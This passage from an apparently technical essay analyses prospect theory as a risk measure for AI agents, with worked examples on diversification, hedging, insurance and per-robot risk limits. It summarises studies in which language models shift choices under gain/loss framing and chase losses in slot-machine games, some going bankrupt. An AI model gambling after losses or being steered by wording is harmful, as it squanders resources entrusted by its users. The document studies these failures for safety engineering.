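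The agent now owes 62 instead of 41. A controller can extract at most 21.8 from these two swaps, the difference between the 59.2 that translation invariance requires and the 37.4 that CPT gives. The exploit depends on moving the reference point. While the reference point stays fixed, a CPT agent has one consistent ranking of final payoffs, and no series of voluntary swaps can take it from one sure payoff to a lower one.

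### Evidence from language models

These consequences follow from the formula by arithmetic. Researchers have observed similar behaviour in large language models, but those models were not trained to maximise CPT-value, so the observations can't confirm the derivations.

The clearest evidence of steering comes from *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026). It adapts a well-known problem in which 600 people are at risk. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain programme, but most prefer the gamble when the certain programme is described as 400 people dying for certain.

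Chandramouli and Gernand gave six older models this problem and three like it, about a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire, each in a gain wording and a loss wording. All six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, chose it every time under the gain wording and 38 per cent of the time under the loss wording.

The gap usually shrank when the models could first read short cards with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. With four cards, it was 4 points for GPT-4.1 but 66 points for GPT-4o-mini, slightly more than with no cards. Chandramouli and Gernand warn that most of the added details counted against the gamble, so part of the improvement may reflect a push towards the safe option rather than less sensitivity to wording.

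Wording affects advice as well as choices. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares answers to high-stakes questions that describe the same probability either as a chance of gain or as a chance of loss. The recommendation changed category in about 37 per cent of comparisons with fixed templates and about 34 per cent with conversational prompts.

Not all models are this susceptible to steering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles and found that conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, while reasoning models were not. The leading reasoning models' choices resembled those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference.

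The closest evidence on gambling after losses is from Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* Six models started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30 per cent of the time, so each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average. They could stop at any time. With a fixed bet of $10, no model went bankrupt in more than about 3 per cent of games. When the models could choose any bet from $5 to $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5 to 72 per cent.

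After a single loss, models that chose their own bets raised the bet as a share of their balance by 58 per cent on average. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10 per cent, only because the balance had shrunk. A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B isolated the effect of choosing a new stake after a loss. The model went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games when it picked one stake of up to $70 and had to keep it, and in 85 per cent when it could pick again every round.

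CPT only partly fits these results. An agent that measured gains and losses from its starting balance would refuse this slot machine at any stake, so it would never have a loss to chase. An agent that measured them from a target of $120 would start $20 short. A $10 bet would give it a 30 per cent chance of reaching the target and a 70 per cent chance of ending up $30 short. It values that bet at −16.4, which it prefers to staying $20 short, so it would play.

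In a related investment game, prompts that encouraged models to set their own goals raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to about 36 per cent. The models given those prompts also raised their targets during play in nearly half the games. An agent that treated its target as a reference point would then stay below it, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether the models treated targets this way. The slot-machine players also raised the share they bet by 28 per cent after wins, which doesn't look like an agent becoming cautious as it recovers.

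### Expected utility also violates translation invariance

One objection is that ordinary, reasonable preferences also violate this axiom. For example, someone who maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth and has 110 would rather lose 60 for certain than take an even chance of losing 100 or nothing, because losing 100 would leave them with only 10. With 1,110, they would prefer the gamble. Adding 1,000 to every outcome reverses their choice, but few people would call that irrational, since a richer person can better afford the risk.

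Among expected-utility maximisers, only those with constant absolute risk aversion satisfy the axiom. Their utility function is linear if they are risk-neutral and exponential otherwise. For a risk-averse agent it is −exp(−bX), where b is the degree of risk aversion, and the corresponding risk is the entropic risk measure, (1/b) ln E[exp(−bX)]. Adding m to every payoff multiplies the expectation by exp(−bm), so taking the logarithm and dividing by b gives a risk that is lower by exactly m.

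Specialists in risk measures sometimes drop the axiom on purpose. *Capturing cash non-additivity and horizon risk via BSDEs and generalized shortfall* (Di Nunno and Rosazza Gianin, 2026) studies measures for long horizons with uncertain interest rates. A guaranteed payment of 100 in ten years is worth less than 100 today, so it should lower the deposit required today by less than 100. The paper's weaker condition requires only that a future payment of m lower the risk by at most m.

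CPT violates even this weaker condition. Adding 100 to both outcomes of a gamble with an even chance of winning 100 or nothing raises its certainty equivalent from 37.4 to about 141, so a guaranteed 100 lowers the CPT risk by nearly 104. Uncertain interest rates therefore can't justify CPT's departure from the axiom.

Violating translation invariance can lead a CPT agent that judges its decisions separately to choose a dominated combination of options, even though CPT respects first-order dominance within each decision. Suppose the agent faces two decisions whose coin tosses are independent. It can take a sure 38 or an even chance of winning 100, and it can take a sure loss of 41 or an even chance of losing 100. Judging each decision separately, it prefers the sure gain and the risky loss, which together pay 38 or −62 with equal probability. The two rejected options together pay 59 or −41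 with equal probability, so both the better and the worse outcome are higher by 21.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that anyone who judges decisions separately and doesn't have constant absolute risk aversion will choose a dominated combination in some simple pair of independent decisions. In their laboratory experiment with real stakes, 28 per cent of participants chose a dominated combination. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, extend the result to people who group some sources of income together and judge the groups separately. Exponential utility, which has constant absolute risk aversion, avoids the problem because it always leads to the same choices whether decisions are judged separately or jointly, as *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) also shows.

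The experiment is based on a pair of decisions, which Ke and Zhang reproduce. The first is between a sure gain of $2.40 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $10. The second is between a sure loss of $7.50 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $10. Taking the sure gain and the risky loss leaves an agent 10 cents worse off for certain than making the opposite choices. A CPT agent with the 1992 parameters narrowly avoids this loss, because it values the first gamble at $2.46 and so turns down the sure $2.40. If the sure gain is raised to $2.48, the agent takes it and ends up 2 cents worse off for certain.

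The objection therefore refutes the claim that every violation of translation invariance is irrational. An agent with logarithmic utility can also choose a dominated combination of options if it judges its decisions separately. But it differs from a CPT agent in two ways that matter for safety. Its choices depend on its total wealth, which nobody can change by redescribing the options. It is also risk-averse at every level of wealth, so extra money changes how much it will pay to avoid a gamble but never makes it prefer a gamble to the gamble's average payoff.

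### Gambling near ruin without prospect theory

Gambling to avoid a loss can also be the best policy for an agent with no reference point. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) calculates optimal policies for a risk-neutral agent in 495 configurations of a simple environment. The agent's position is a number, and if it falls to zero or below, the agent is ruined and cannot recover. At each step the agent chooses between a safe move of fixed size and a risky move that may raise or lower its position. It maximises expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

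When both moves improve the agent's position on average, it chooses the safe move near ruin. In one configuration, the safe move gains 1, while the risky move has a 65 per cent chance of gaining 24 and otherwise loses 30. The risky move gains 5.1 on average, but the agent chooses the safe one in the 30 positions closest to ruin, where losing 30 would ruin it.

When both moves lose on average, the agent gambles near ruin. In another configuration, the safe move loses 16, while the risky move has a 40 per cent chance of gaining 30 and otherwise loses 50, which is worse by 2 on average. But an agent at position 10 is ruined at once if it plays safe, and has a 40 per cent chance of surviving the step if it gambles. Every policy eventually leads to ruin, but discounting makes later ruin less bad. The agent gambles in the 16 positions closest to ruin and plays safe in the positions just beyond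 them. In all 69 declining configurations Chen tested, the agent gambled in the positions closest to ruin.

The growing configurations also produce something like loss aversion. Far from ruin the agent always takes the risky move, and its value falls short of what it would be if ruin were impossible. A win multiplies this shortfall by some factor z below 1. A loss r times as large as the win multiplies it by z^(−r). The value lost after a bad outcome, divided by the value gained after a good one, is therefore

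λ = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z), where β[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1.

Here p is the chance of winning and β is the discount factor. In the growing configuration above, λ is about 2.23, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, but the match depends on the parameters. For wins and losses of equal size and β = 0.95, λ rises from 1.55 at p = 0.55 to 4.34 at p = 0.80.

An agent that learned by trial and error, without knowing the rules in advance, reproduced the main features of both policies. The pattern also held under random noise of up to half the size of the risky loss.

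Chen claims only that irreversible failure is enough to produce this behaviour, not that it explains human choices. Even so, the result means that an engineer who sees an agent take long shots near failure can't conclude from that behaviour alone that its objective distorts gains and losses, as CPT does. Replacing CPT with expected reward might not stop the gambling.

To tell the two causes apart, the engineer could add a constant to the return of every possible episode without moving the point of ruin. A risk-neutral agent's policy would stay the same, but a CPT agent's might change. Moving the point of ruin and leaving the returns alone would test for Chen's mechanism.

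That mechanism doesn't explain the slot-machine results either. Bankruptcy was irreversible there too, but the models could stop and keep their remaining money, and a risk-neutral player who knew the odds would have done so immediately.

Minimising CVaR would prevent the gambling in Chen's declining environment, but an engineer might not want the result. At position 10, the agent is ruined in 60 per cent of cases if it gambles and in all cases if it plays safe. An agent that minimises CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of cases ignores the 40 per cent chance of survival. It compares ruin after losing 50 with ruin after losing 16, and chooses the safe move because the loss is smaller, even though ruin is then certain.

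CPT adds a tendency to gamble when nothing irreversible is at stake. A trading agent that has a million in its account and has missed its daily target by 50 is nowhere near ruin. A risk-neutral agent would reject any bet with a negative expected payoff, but a CPT agent that measures gains and losses from the target would accept some of these bets.

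## Pooling independent risks

Subadditivity and convexity are about holding two uncertain positions at once. When the positions are independent, a good result from one often makes up for a bad result from the other, so their average varies less than either position alone. This is never a drawback under a coherent measure, but a CPT agent sometimes regards it as one, depending on whether the outcomes are gains or losses and on how likely they are.

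### Three pairs of gambles

An even chance of losing 100 has a CPT risk of 40.8. Two such independent gambles together give a 25 per cent chance of losing 200, a 50 per cent chance of losing 100 and a 25 per cent chance of losing nothing.

1. The weight of losing 200 is w−(0.25) ≈ 0.294.
2. The chance of losing at least 100 is 75 per cent, and w−(0.75) ≈ 0.626. The weight of losing exactly 100 is the difference, about 0.333.
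3. With an exponent of 0.88, losing 200 is only 1.84 times as bad as losing 100. The pair is therefore 0.294 × 1.84 + 0.333, or about 0.873, times as bad as a sure loss of 100.
4. The sure loss with that value is 100 × 0.873^(1/0.88), or about 85.7.

The separate risks add up to only 81.5, so subadditivity fails. Convexity also fails, because a half share in each gamble has a CPT risk of 42.9, more than the 40.8 for a full share in one. CVaR over the worst half of cases is 100 for each gamble and 150 for the pair, because losses of 200 and 100 are equally likely in the pair's worst half.

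The result is different when the losses are rare. A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 has a CPT risk of about 2.55. Two such independent chances together have a risk of 4.37, which is less than the sum of their separate risks, 5.11, so the agent prefers to pool them.

An agent that follows cumulative prospect theory prefers not to pool rare gains. It values a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 at 3.72, but a half share in each of two such independent chances at only 2.99, although the expected payoff is 1 in both cases. An agent that minimises CVaR, at any level, likes the half shares at least as much as the single chance.

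The table shows how much each part of the formula contributes to the failure of subadditivity. Each entry gives the sum of the two separate risks, followed by the risk of the pair. Subadditivity fails where the second number is larger.

| Two independent positions | Full CPT formula | Curvature of v only | Probability weighting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of losing 100 | 81.5, 85.7 | 91.0, 95.5 | 90.8, 92.0 |
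| 1% chance of losing 100 | 5.11, 4.37 | 1.07, 1.17 | 7.93, 6.39 |
| 1% chance of winning 100 | −7.45, −5.99 | −1.07, −1.17 | −11.05, −8.45 |

Curvature works against pooling for both kinds of loss, as it did for the heads-and-tails pair. For gains it favours pooling, but only slightly.

Probability weighting can make a pair of risks look better or worse than the same risks taken separately. If v is linear and each position has a chance p of losing 100, the pair's weighted loss is 100 × [w−(p²) + w−(2p − p²)], compared with 100 × 2w−(p) for the two positions taken separately. Near zero the weighting curve rises steeply and then flattens, so raising the chance of a loss from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent raises its weight by only 57 per cent. Pooling therefore makes rare losses seem less bad and rare gains less attractive. In both cases, this effect outweighs the small effect of curvature in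 v.

Prelec notes in *The Probability Weighting Function* that several empirical weighting curves cross the diagonal, where the weight equals the probability, at about one third. With the 1992 parameters, a CPT agent likes to pool two independent losses of 100 if each has a probability below about 34 per cent, and dislikes it above that. The preference reverses for gains. The agent values two independent 50 per cent chances of winning 100 at 79.0 when they are pooled, compared with a total of 74.8 when they are separate.

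### Limits on the parts of a system

Subadditivity lets an operator delegate by giving each part of a system its own risk limit. *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* (2017) calls this a practical advantage for companies that divide a risk limit among departments. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* makes the same point with the question of how a bank that knows only the VaR of each branch could estimate its total risk.

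Suppose an operator wants to keep the CPT risk of a fleet of ten robots below 410 and so gives each robot a limit of 41. Each robot has an independent even chance of losing 100, and the CPT risk of that gamble is within the limit. The CPT risk of the whole fleet is about 471, above the 410 target. If the operator instead measures risk by CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, the robots' separate risks add up to 1,000 and the fleet's risk is 623, so limits on the robots do bound the fleet's risk.

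The gap grows with the size of the fleet. CPT risk per robot is 40.8 for one robot, 42.9 for two, 45.0 for four and 47.1 for ten, and it approaches the expected loss of 50 in larger fleets. The separate limits are misleading because each one is below the expected loss. In this example, an operator could cover the gap by adding 23 per cent to the sum of the separate risks.

No such margin works when some parts of the system have rare gains and others have rare losses. For example, if one sub-agent has a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 and another has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing 100, their CPT risks are −3.72 and 2.55. These add up to −1.17, so the pair looks better than nothing. Evaluated together, the two gambles have a CPT risk of 0.85 and look worse than nothing. Loss aversion causes the reversal, because its factor of 2.25 affects the certainty equivalent only when gains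 and losses are evaluated together. For a gamble with only losses, the factor applies to both the gamble and the equivalent sure loss, so it cancels out.

CPT risk is positively homogeneous, so multiplying these stakes by a thousand makes the sum about −1,170 and the risk of the pair about 850. An operator who credited the first sub-agent's negative figure against other limits could approve any amount of this combined risk.

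Financial regulation has similar loopholes. *Solvency II* proves that a sophisticated insurance firm can completely get around capital rules based on VaR and a class of similar measures, unless the regulator also computes requirements from a consolidated balance sheet. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* notes that VaR can give a large firm an incentive to split in two. An owner whose deposits depended on CPT risk would have the same incentive, because registering the ten robots as ten companies would lower the total deposit from 471 to 408.

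An operator can avoid these problems by computing the risk of the whole directly instead of adding up the CPT risks of the parts. But this requires working out how the parts depend on one another, and delegation is attractive partly because it avoids that work.

### A preference for failing together

The next problem remains even when the agent evaluates the whole system. Mao and Wang (2019), in *Risk Aversion in Regulatory Capital Principles*, define diversification consistency, a weaker requirement than convexity. It compares the total risk of a pair of positions with that of a comonotone pair that has the same marginal distributions. The comonotone pair offers no diversification, so its total risk should be at least as high.

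CPT violates this requirement. If two robots each have an even chance of losing 100 and always fail together, the pair has an even chance of losing 200, with a CPT risk of 81.5. If they fail independently, the risk is 85.7. A CPT agent would therefore rather give both robots the same unreliable map than give them two unreliable maps with unrelated errors. The expected loss is 100 in both cases, but the shared map doubles the chance of losing 200.

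Engineers usually try to prevent simultaneous failures of this sort. If each map fails only 1 per cent of the time, the CPT agent also prefers independent failures, rating their risk at 4.37 and that of simultaneous failures at 5.11. So the agent prefers failing together when losses are likely, but not in the rare disasters that most worry safety engineers.

However, an ambitious reference point can make an agent prefer robots that fail together, because it can turn a system with no losses into one with likely losses. Suppose each of two robots earns either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. If the agent counts from zero, it prefers independent robots, which it values at 79.0, to robots that succeed or fail together, which it values at 74.8. If it counts from a target of 200 for the pair, any total below 200 is a loss, and its preference reverses.

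Mao and Wang also show that a measure can violate convexity without having this preference. They prove that, for monotone and translation-invariant measures, diversification consistency is equivalent to respecting second-order stochastic dominance. One of their examples is whichever is smaller, the CVaR over the worst half of outcomes or the midpoint between the expected loss and the worst possible loss. Suppose one robot loses 100 half of the time, and another loses 100 only in a third of those same cases. Their separate risks are 75 and 33.3, which add up to 108.3, but their joint risk is 133.3.

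Separate limits fail with this measure too, but an agent that minimised it would never prefer a gamble to its average payoff. Such measures also have practical uses. If ten experts each assess a risk with a convex measure and the operator discards the highest assessment as a possible outlier, the second-highest is still consistent with second-order dominance but may not be convex. Mao and Wang say they are not suggesting that regulators drop convexity.

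### What a taste for diversification implies

Some of the conflict between CPT and diversification does not depend on the particular parameters used in the numerical examples. *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes* (He, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that want to diversify only across certain kinds of pairs of gambles. An agent is weakly risk-averse if it always likes receiving a gamble's average payoff for certain at least as much as the gamble itself. A strongly risk-averse agent also never prefers the more spread-out of two gambles with the same average.

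Their theorem for independent positions with the same distribution has a short proof.

1. Suppose the agent likes a half-and-half blend of two independent copies of a gamble at least as much as one copy.
2. The blend is itself a gamble, so the agent also accepts a blend of two independent copies of the blend. After n rounds it holds the average of 2^n copies of the original gamble.
3. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the gamble's expected payoff.
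4. If the agent's preferences are continuous, it must like the expected payoff at least as much as the original gamble. It is therefore weakly risk-averse.

A CPT agent prefers an even chance of losing 100 to a sure loss of 50, so it isn't weakly risk-averse and must refuse to blend at some stage. With the 1992 parameters, it refuses in the first round, in which the risk rises from 40.8 to 42.9. With different parameters, it might refuse in a later round or with another gamble, but it must refuse at some point as long as its preferences are continuous and it prefers some gamble to getting that gamble's average for certain.

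He and his colleagues show why the continuity condition matters with the example of an agent that ranks gambles only by their best possible payoff. It is indifferent to pooling independent positions that it ranks equally, because the blend has the same best payoff as each position. But it is as far from risk averse as an agent can be, since it would exchange a sure 99 for a one-in-a-million chance of 100. It violates continuity because its preferences jump when the probability of the best payoff falls to zero.

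The 1992 formula has no such jump. If a sequence of gambles with bounded payoffs approaches a limit, the probabilities of exceeding almost every level converge. The CPT-values then converge too, because v, w+ and w− are all continuous. The theorem therefore applies, though it wouldn't apply to a version of CPT in which w+ jumped upwards as soon as a gain became possible.

The result of He and colleagues for opposed positions also covers that version. Two positions are opposed if one never rises when the other rises. Each blend of opposed copies at least halves the range of possible payoffs, so the result needs only a weaker kind of continuity, which holds whenever v is continuous. For example, two opposed copies of a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 never win together, so a half share in each gives a 2 per cent chance of 50. Blending two opposed copies of that gamble gives a 4 per cent chance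 of 25. The 1992 agent values these three gambles at 3.72, 2.88 and 2.19, although the expected payoff stays at 1, so it would refuse both blends.

Refusing to pool independent risks does not prove that an agent likes risk. An agent can, for example, never prefer a gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain, yet prefer a one-third chance of winning 3 to half shares in two independent gambles of that kind. An engineer who sees an agent refuse to diversify would also need to offer it sure payments before concluding that it seeks risk.

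An agent wants to diversify across all exchangeable pairs if and only if it is strongly risk-averse. A pair is exchangeable if its joint probabilities stay the same when the two positions swap places. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2016) surveys the older results and shows that, in expected-utility theory, weak risk aversion, strong risk aversion and a preference for diversification are each equivalent to having a concave utility function. In rank-dependent models, these attitudes also depend on the probability weights.

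Wakker and Yang (2021), in *Concave/convex weighting and utility functions for risk*, assume that preferences fit a model such as prospect theory and ask what follows if the agent likes to diversify in general. They do not assume continuity. Applied separately to gains and losses, their results require a pessimistic weighting function and a concave value function for each, much as Zhang and colleagues found for a convex shortfall. The 1992 formula meets only one of these conditions, a concave value function for gains. So changing only the value function, or only the weights, cannot make the agent like diversification in general.

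De Giorgi and Mahmoud attribute poor diversification under CPT mainly to how choices are framed and to the convexity of v for losses. These causes explain the even-chance example but not the raffle tickets, where v is concave and the agent fails to diversify only because of w+.

A preference for diversification requires only quasiconvexity, a weaker condition than convexity. It means that the risk of a blend must not exceed the larger of the two separate risks. CPT risk fails this condition too, because the half shares have a risk of 42.9 and each separate risk is 40.8. Its failure of convexity alone would not have shown this. Quasiconvexity implies convexity if the measure is translation-invariant, but CPT risk is not. Quasiconvexity depends only on how the measure ranks risks, so no order-preserving rescaling of the CPT-value can restore it.

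Holding half shares in two positions is different from tossing a coin to choose between them. If each position has an even chance of losing 100, an agent that tosses a coin still has an even chance of losing 100, and its CPT risk is still 40.8. Wakker and Yang treat the two kinds of mixing as distinct in general. An agent that picks at random between two policies is therefore not diversifying, even if it uses each one half of the time.

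### Objections to subadditivity

Although not everyone accepts that pooling should always lower the required capital, Rau-Bredow says that academics, practitioners and regulators now generally accept the axiom. Rau-Bredow also says that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its market risk rules partly for this reason. *Expected Shortfall* allows no exceptions, stating that "no sensible set of axioms could in any case admit sub-additivity violations".

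Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2008), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?*, object that a merger can increase the risk of a shortfall when the merged company is allowed to hold less capital. In the example of the even-chance gambles, two firms that each hold their CVaR over the worst half, which is 100, can never run short. The merged firm needs to hold only 150, so it is short by 50 if it loses 200, which has a probability of 25 per cent. Dhaene and colleagues propose adding a condition to protect the regulator, and find that VaR satisfies it at a particular confidence level.

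The merger increases the shortfall only because the capital requirement falls. If the merged firm kept all 200, it could never run short. More generally, if total capital is unchanged, a merged firm's shortfall is never larger than the sum of the separate shortfalls, because spare capital in one part can cover losses in the other. The objection is therefore strongest against measures that greatly reduce the capital requirement when risks are pooled, and a regulator can respond by choosing a stricter level of CVaR. CVaR over the worst 25 per cent of cases, for example, requires 100 for each firm and 200 for the merged one.

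Pooling can also make systems fail together. A company that keeps a dangerous business in a separate subsidiary can let the subsidiary fail without losing everything else, and if two robots have separate batteries, one flat battery cannot stop both. But subadditivity compares the risks of X and Y with the risk of X + Y, which assumes that joining the positions leaves their payoffs unchanged. If the joined robots share a battery, their combined payoff is no longer X + Y, and the axiom does not require a discount. An engineer has to model the new dependence before applying any risk measure.

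The objection about size is that doubling a holding may more than double its risk when the position is too large to sell quickly. *Star-shaped Risk Measures* (2021) drops positive homogeneity and subadditivity, and keeps only a weaker condition called star-shapedness. As *Risk measures beyond frictionless markets* (2021) explains, this condition means that capital per unit of exposure never falls as a position grows.

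Convex measures, such as the entropic risk measure, can answer the objection about size while still rewarding diversification. The table compares the entropic measure with CPT risk and CVaR for even chances of losing 100, with b, the degree of risk aversion, set to 0.01.

| Position | CPT risk | CVaR, worst half | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gamble | 40.8 | 100 | 62.0 |
| Half shares in two independent gambles | 42.9 | 75 | 56.2 |
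| Two independent gambles | 85.7 | 150 | 124.0 |
| Two gambles that lose together | 81.5 | 200 | 143.4 |

The entropic measure also violates subadditivity, but only for the gambles that lose together, whose joint risk of 143.4 exceeds the sum of their separate risks, 124.0. The risks of independent gambles add exactly, and holding half shares in two of them is safer than holding one whole gamble. An operator could therefore set separate limits for independent robots but would need a larger allowance for robots that fail together.

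Critics of subadditivity want more capital for common failures and for very large positions, but CPT provides neither. It instead violates subadditivity for independent gambles, whose joint risk exceeds the sum of their separate risks. For gambles that lose together, the risks add up exactly. CPT risk also grows in proportion to the size of a position, so an even chance of losing a billion receives no extra allowance for its size.

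## Hedging and insurance

An agent hedges when it takes a second position whose results offset those of the first. If one position loses 100 on heads and another loses 100 on tails, holding half of each is a perfect hedge, because it replaces an expected loss of 50 with a sure loss of 50. A CPT agent refuses this hedge because it values either position alone at −40.8, so it would accept only if someone paid it 9.2.

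The property that fails here is preference for sure diversification. If an agent with this property is indifferent between several positions, and some blend of them pays a fixed amount for certain, it likes that amount at least as much as any of the positions. De Giorgi and Mahmoud report that, for monotone and suitably continuous preferences, this property is equivalent to weak risk aversion, whatever model the preferences follow.

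1. Rotate the payoffs among the three states to get two more gambles with the same chances of the same payoffs.
2. An agent that cares only about probabilities and payoffs is indifferent between the three gambles.
3. A third of each pays the average for certain, because every state now contains all three payoffs.
4. An agent that prefers sure diversification must therefore like the average at least as much as the original gamble.

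So an agent that prefers even one such gamble to its average payoff will refuse at least one perfect hedge. The theorem on opposed pairs extends this result to hedges that remove only part of the risk.

In *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2023) give another characterization of weak risk aversion. They compare full insurance with an equally priced contract that has the same probability of each payout but pays out under different conditions. For example, a grape grower who fears heavy rain can buy either rain insurance or equally priced drought insurance. They prove that an agent is weakly risk-averse if and only if it always prefers the contract that covers its own risk. The theorem applies to CPT agents, which are not weakly risk-averse, so they must sometimes prefer the contract that doesn't cover their risk.

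Such a case is easy to find with the 1992 parameters. Suppose half of all years are too wet and half too dry, and a wet year costs the grower 100. One policy pays 100 in wet years, the other pays 100 in dry years, and each costs 60. The rain policy leaves the grower with a sure loss of 60. The drought policy leaves a loss of 160 in wet years and a gain of 40 in dry ones, which a CPT agent treats as equivalent to a sure loss of 56.3. If it has to buy one of the two, it therefore buys the drought policy, even though that makes its bad years worse. If each policy costs 50, the agent correctly chooses the rain policy, but only by a narrow margin, because it treats the drought policy as equivalent to a sure loss of 50.4. An agent that minimises CVaR never prefers the drought policy, at any price or CVaR level.

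### When the agent buys insurance

The wet year had a probability of one half. When a loss is less likely than that, a CPT agent may be keen to insure. The most it will pay to remove a chance p of losing L is its CPT risk, L × w−(p)^(1/0.88). A fair premium is the expected loss, pL. The agent therefore buys full insurance at a fair price when w−(p)^(1/0.88) is greater than p, which is true only for probabilities below about 0.245.

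With probability weighting alone, the agent would buy fairly priced insurance when the probability of loss is below about 0.38. The curvature of v lowers this threshold. Because v is convex for losses, an agent without probability weighting would always prefer the gamble to fairly priced insurance.

The table gives the highest premium for a possible loss of 100. The last column shows the median cash equivalents for the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study, scaled to a loss of 100 where the stakes differed.

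| Chance of losing 100 | Fair premium | Highest premium under CPT | Median student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.55 | 1.5 and 3.5 |
| 5% | 5 | 8.3 | 8 |
| 10% | 10 | 13.4 | 11.5 and 16 |
| 25% | 25 | 24.8 | 23.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 40.8 | 42 to 44.5 |
| 75% | 75 | 58.8 | 63 |
| 95% | 95 | 83.1 | 84 |

As the chance of a loss rises, the students' choices also switch from mostly risk-averse to mostly risk-seeking somewhere between 10 and 25 per cent. When the chance was at most 10 per cent, 80 per cent of their choices were risk-averse, and when it was at least 50 per cent, 87 per cent were risk-seeking. The parameters come from the same students, so this is not an independent test.

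For rare losses, the overpayment grows as the probability falls. The agent would pay 2.6 times the expected loss to remove a 1 per cent chance of loss, 4.4 times for one in a thousand and about 20 times for one in a million. The last two multiples depend on the part of the weighting curve with the least evidence behind it.

Every risk-averse agent pays more than the expected loss for insurance, so overpaying is not a sign of incoherence. An agent that minimises CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of cases would pay up to 20 to remove the 1 per cent chance, about eight times as much as the CPT agent. CPT differs from a coherent measure such as CVaR in the lower half of the table, where the CPT agent will not pay even the expected loss.

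A CPT agent that can choose how much of a loss to insure at a fair price will insure all of it or none. More coverage moves the two possible losses closer together along a convex curve while their weights stay fixed, so the CPT-value is a convex function of the amount covered and has its maximum at one end. A little coverage can therefore be worse than none even when full coverage is better. For example, an uninsured 10 per cent chance of losing 100 has a CPT risk of 13.36. Full coverage, for a premium of 10, lowers the risk to 10, but covering a twentieth of the loss, for a premium of 0.5, raises it to 13.46. An agent that adjusted its coverage in small steps, and kept only the steps that lowered its CPT risk, would stay uninsured.

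*Insurance Demand under Prospect Theory* also finds that people buy full insurance or none, but it finds them more inclined to insure as the loss becomes more likely. It applies the 1992 value function with two other reference points. One is the wealth a person would have in each state without insurance, so the premium is a loss in good years and the net payout is a gain in bad ones. The other is their wealth after buying full insurance.

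The value function does have this effect when probabilities are undistorted. From the first of these reference points, a person buys fair insurance only if the loss is at least 99.9 per cent certain, and from the other, only if its chance exceeds about 0.12 per cent. Adding the 1992 weights reverses the direction in both cases, so the person insures when the chance of loss is below about 4 per cent from the first reference point and below about 96 per cent from the other. The exact threshold of 0.245 therefore depends on measuring gains and losses from the no-loss outcome, but with the full formula the person insures against a 1 per cent chance of loss from all three reference points.

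Evidence on insurance decisions gives CPT only partial support. *Valuing Insurance Against Small Probability Risks* (Mankaï, Marchand and Le, 2024) combined 38 studies that asked people what they would pay to insure property and other material losses against unlikely events. The average answer was 87 per cent of the expected loss, whereas CPT predicts well over 100 per cent. People offered more, relative to the expected loss, when the probability was very small and when the study stated it. Both findings are consistent with people overweighting small probabilities that they attend to.

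The low average may partly reflect people who ignore a risk once it falls below their level of concern, a habit Mankaï and colleagues discuss. The weighting function has no such cut-off, so an agent that maximises the formula would insure against remote dangers more readily than the people it is supposed to resemble.

### Why loss aversion matters only for some hedges

An agent that strongly dislikes losses can still refuse a free hedge, because the loss-aversion factor cancels out of comparisons in which every outcome is a loss. Raising the factor from 2.25 to 10 would lower the CPT-value of an even chance of losing 100 from −58.8 to −261, but the certainty equivalent would still be −40.8.

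Now suppose that one position wins 100 on heads and loses 100 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Holding half of each pays nothing whichever way the coin lands. The agent values each position at −22.3, so it would pay up to 22.3 for the hedge. Here the hedge removes both a gain and a loss, and the factor of 2.25 applies only to the loss.

If a coin flip decides between losing 100 and winning some smaller amount, the agent prefers getting the average outcome for certain if the possible gain is more than about 33.

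### Portfolio insurance

Stock portfolios can both gain and lose, so loss aversion should make CPT investors want to protect them. Dichtl and Drobetz (2011), in *Portfolio insurance and prospect theory investors*, tested this by simulation. They compared four strategies that limit losses by moving money between stocks and cash:

- Stop-loss holds only stocks, and sells them all if the portfolio falls to the level needed to guarantee a chosen floor.
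- The synthetic put adjusts the mix to imitate an option to sell at a fixed price.
- Constant proportion portfolio insurance (CPPI) invests in stocks a multiple, here five, of the portfolio's cushion above the floor.
- Time invariant portfolio protection (TIPP) works like CPPI but raises the floor whenever the portfolio reaches a new high.

Dichtl and Drobetz ran 100,000 simulations for each of four markets, which combined expected stock returns of 9 or 11.5 per cent with volatility of 20 or 30 per cent. Each simulation covered a year of 250 trading days, with a floor equal to the initial investment. Cash earned 4.5 per cent, and buying and then selling cost 0.1 per cent in total. Dichtl and Drobetz counted any positive return as a gain and used the 1992 value function, but took their probability weights from later research.

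They added the parts of CPT one at a time. The table gives their results for the market with a 9 per cent return and 20 per cent volatility.

| Strategy | Mean return (%) | Value with curvature only | With loss aversion added | Full CPT-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 9.03 | 5.92 | 2.41 | −0.02 |
| Half stocks, half cash | 6.76 | 4.84 | 3.60 | 2.00 |
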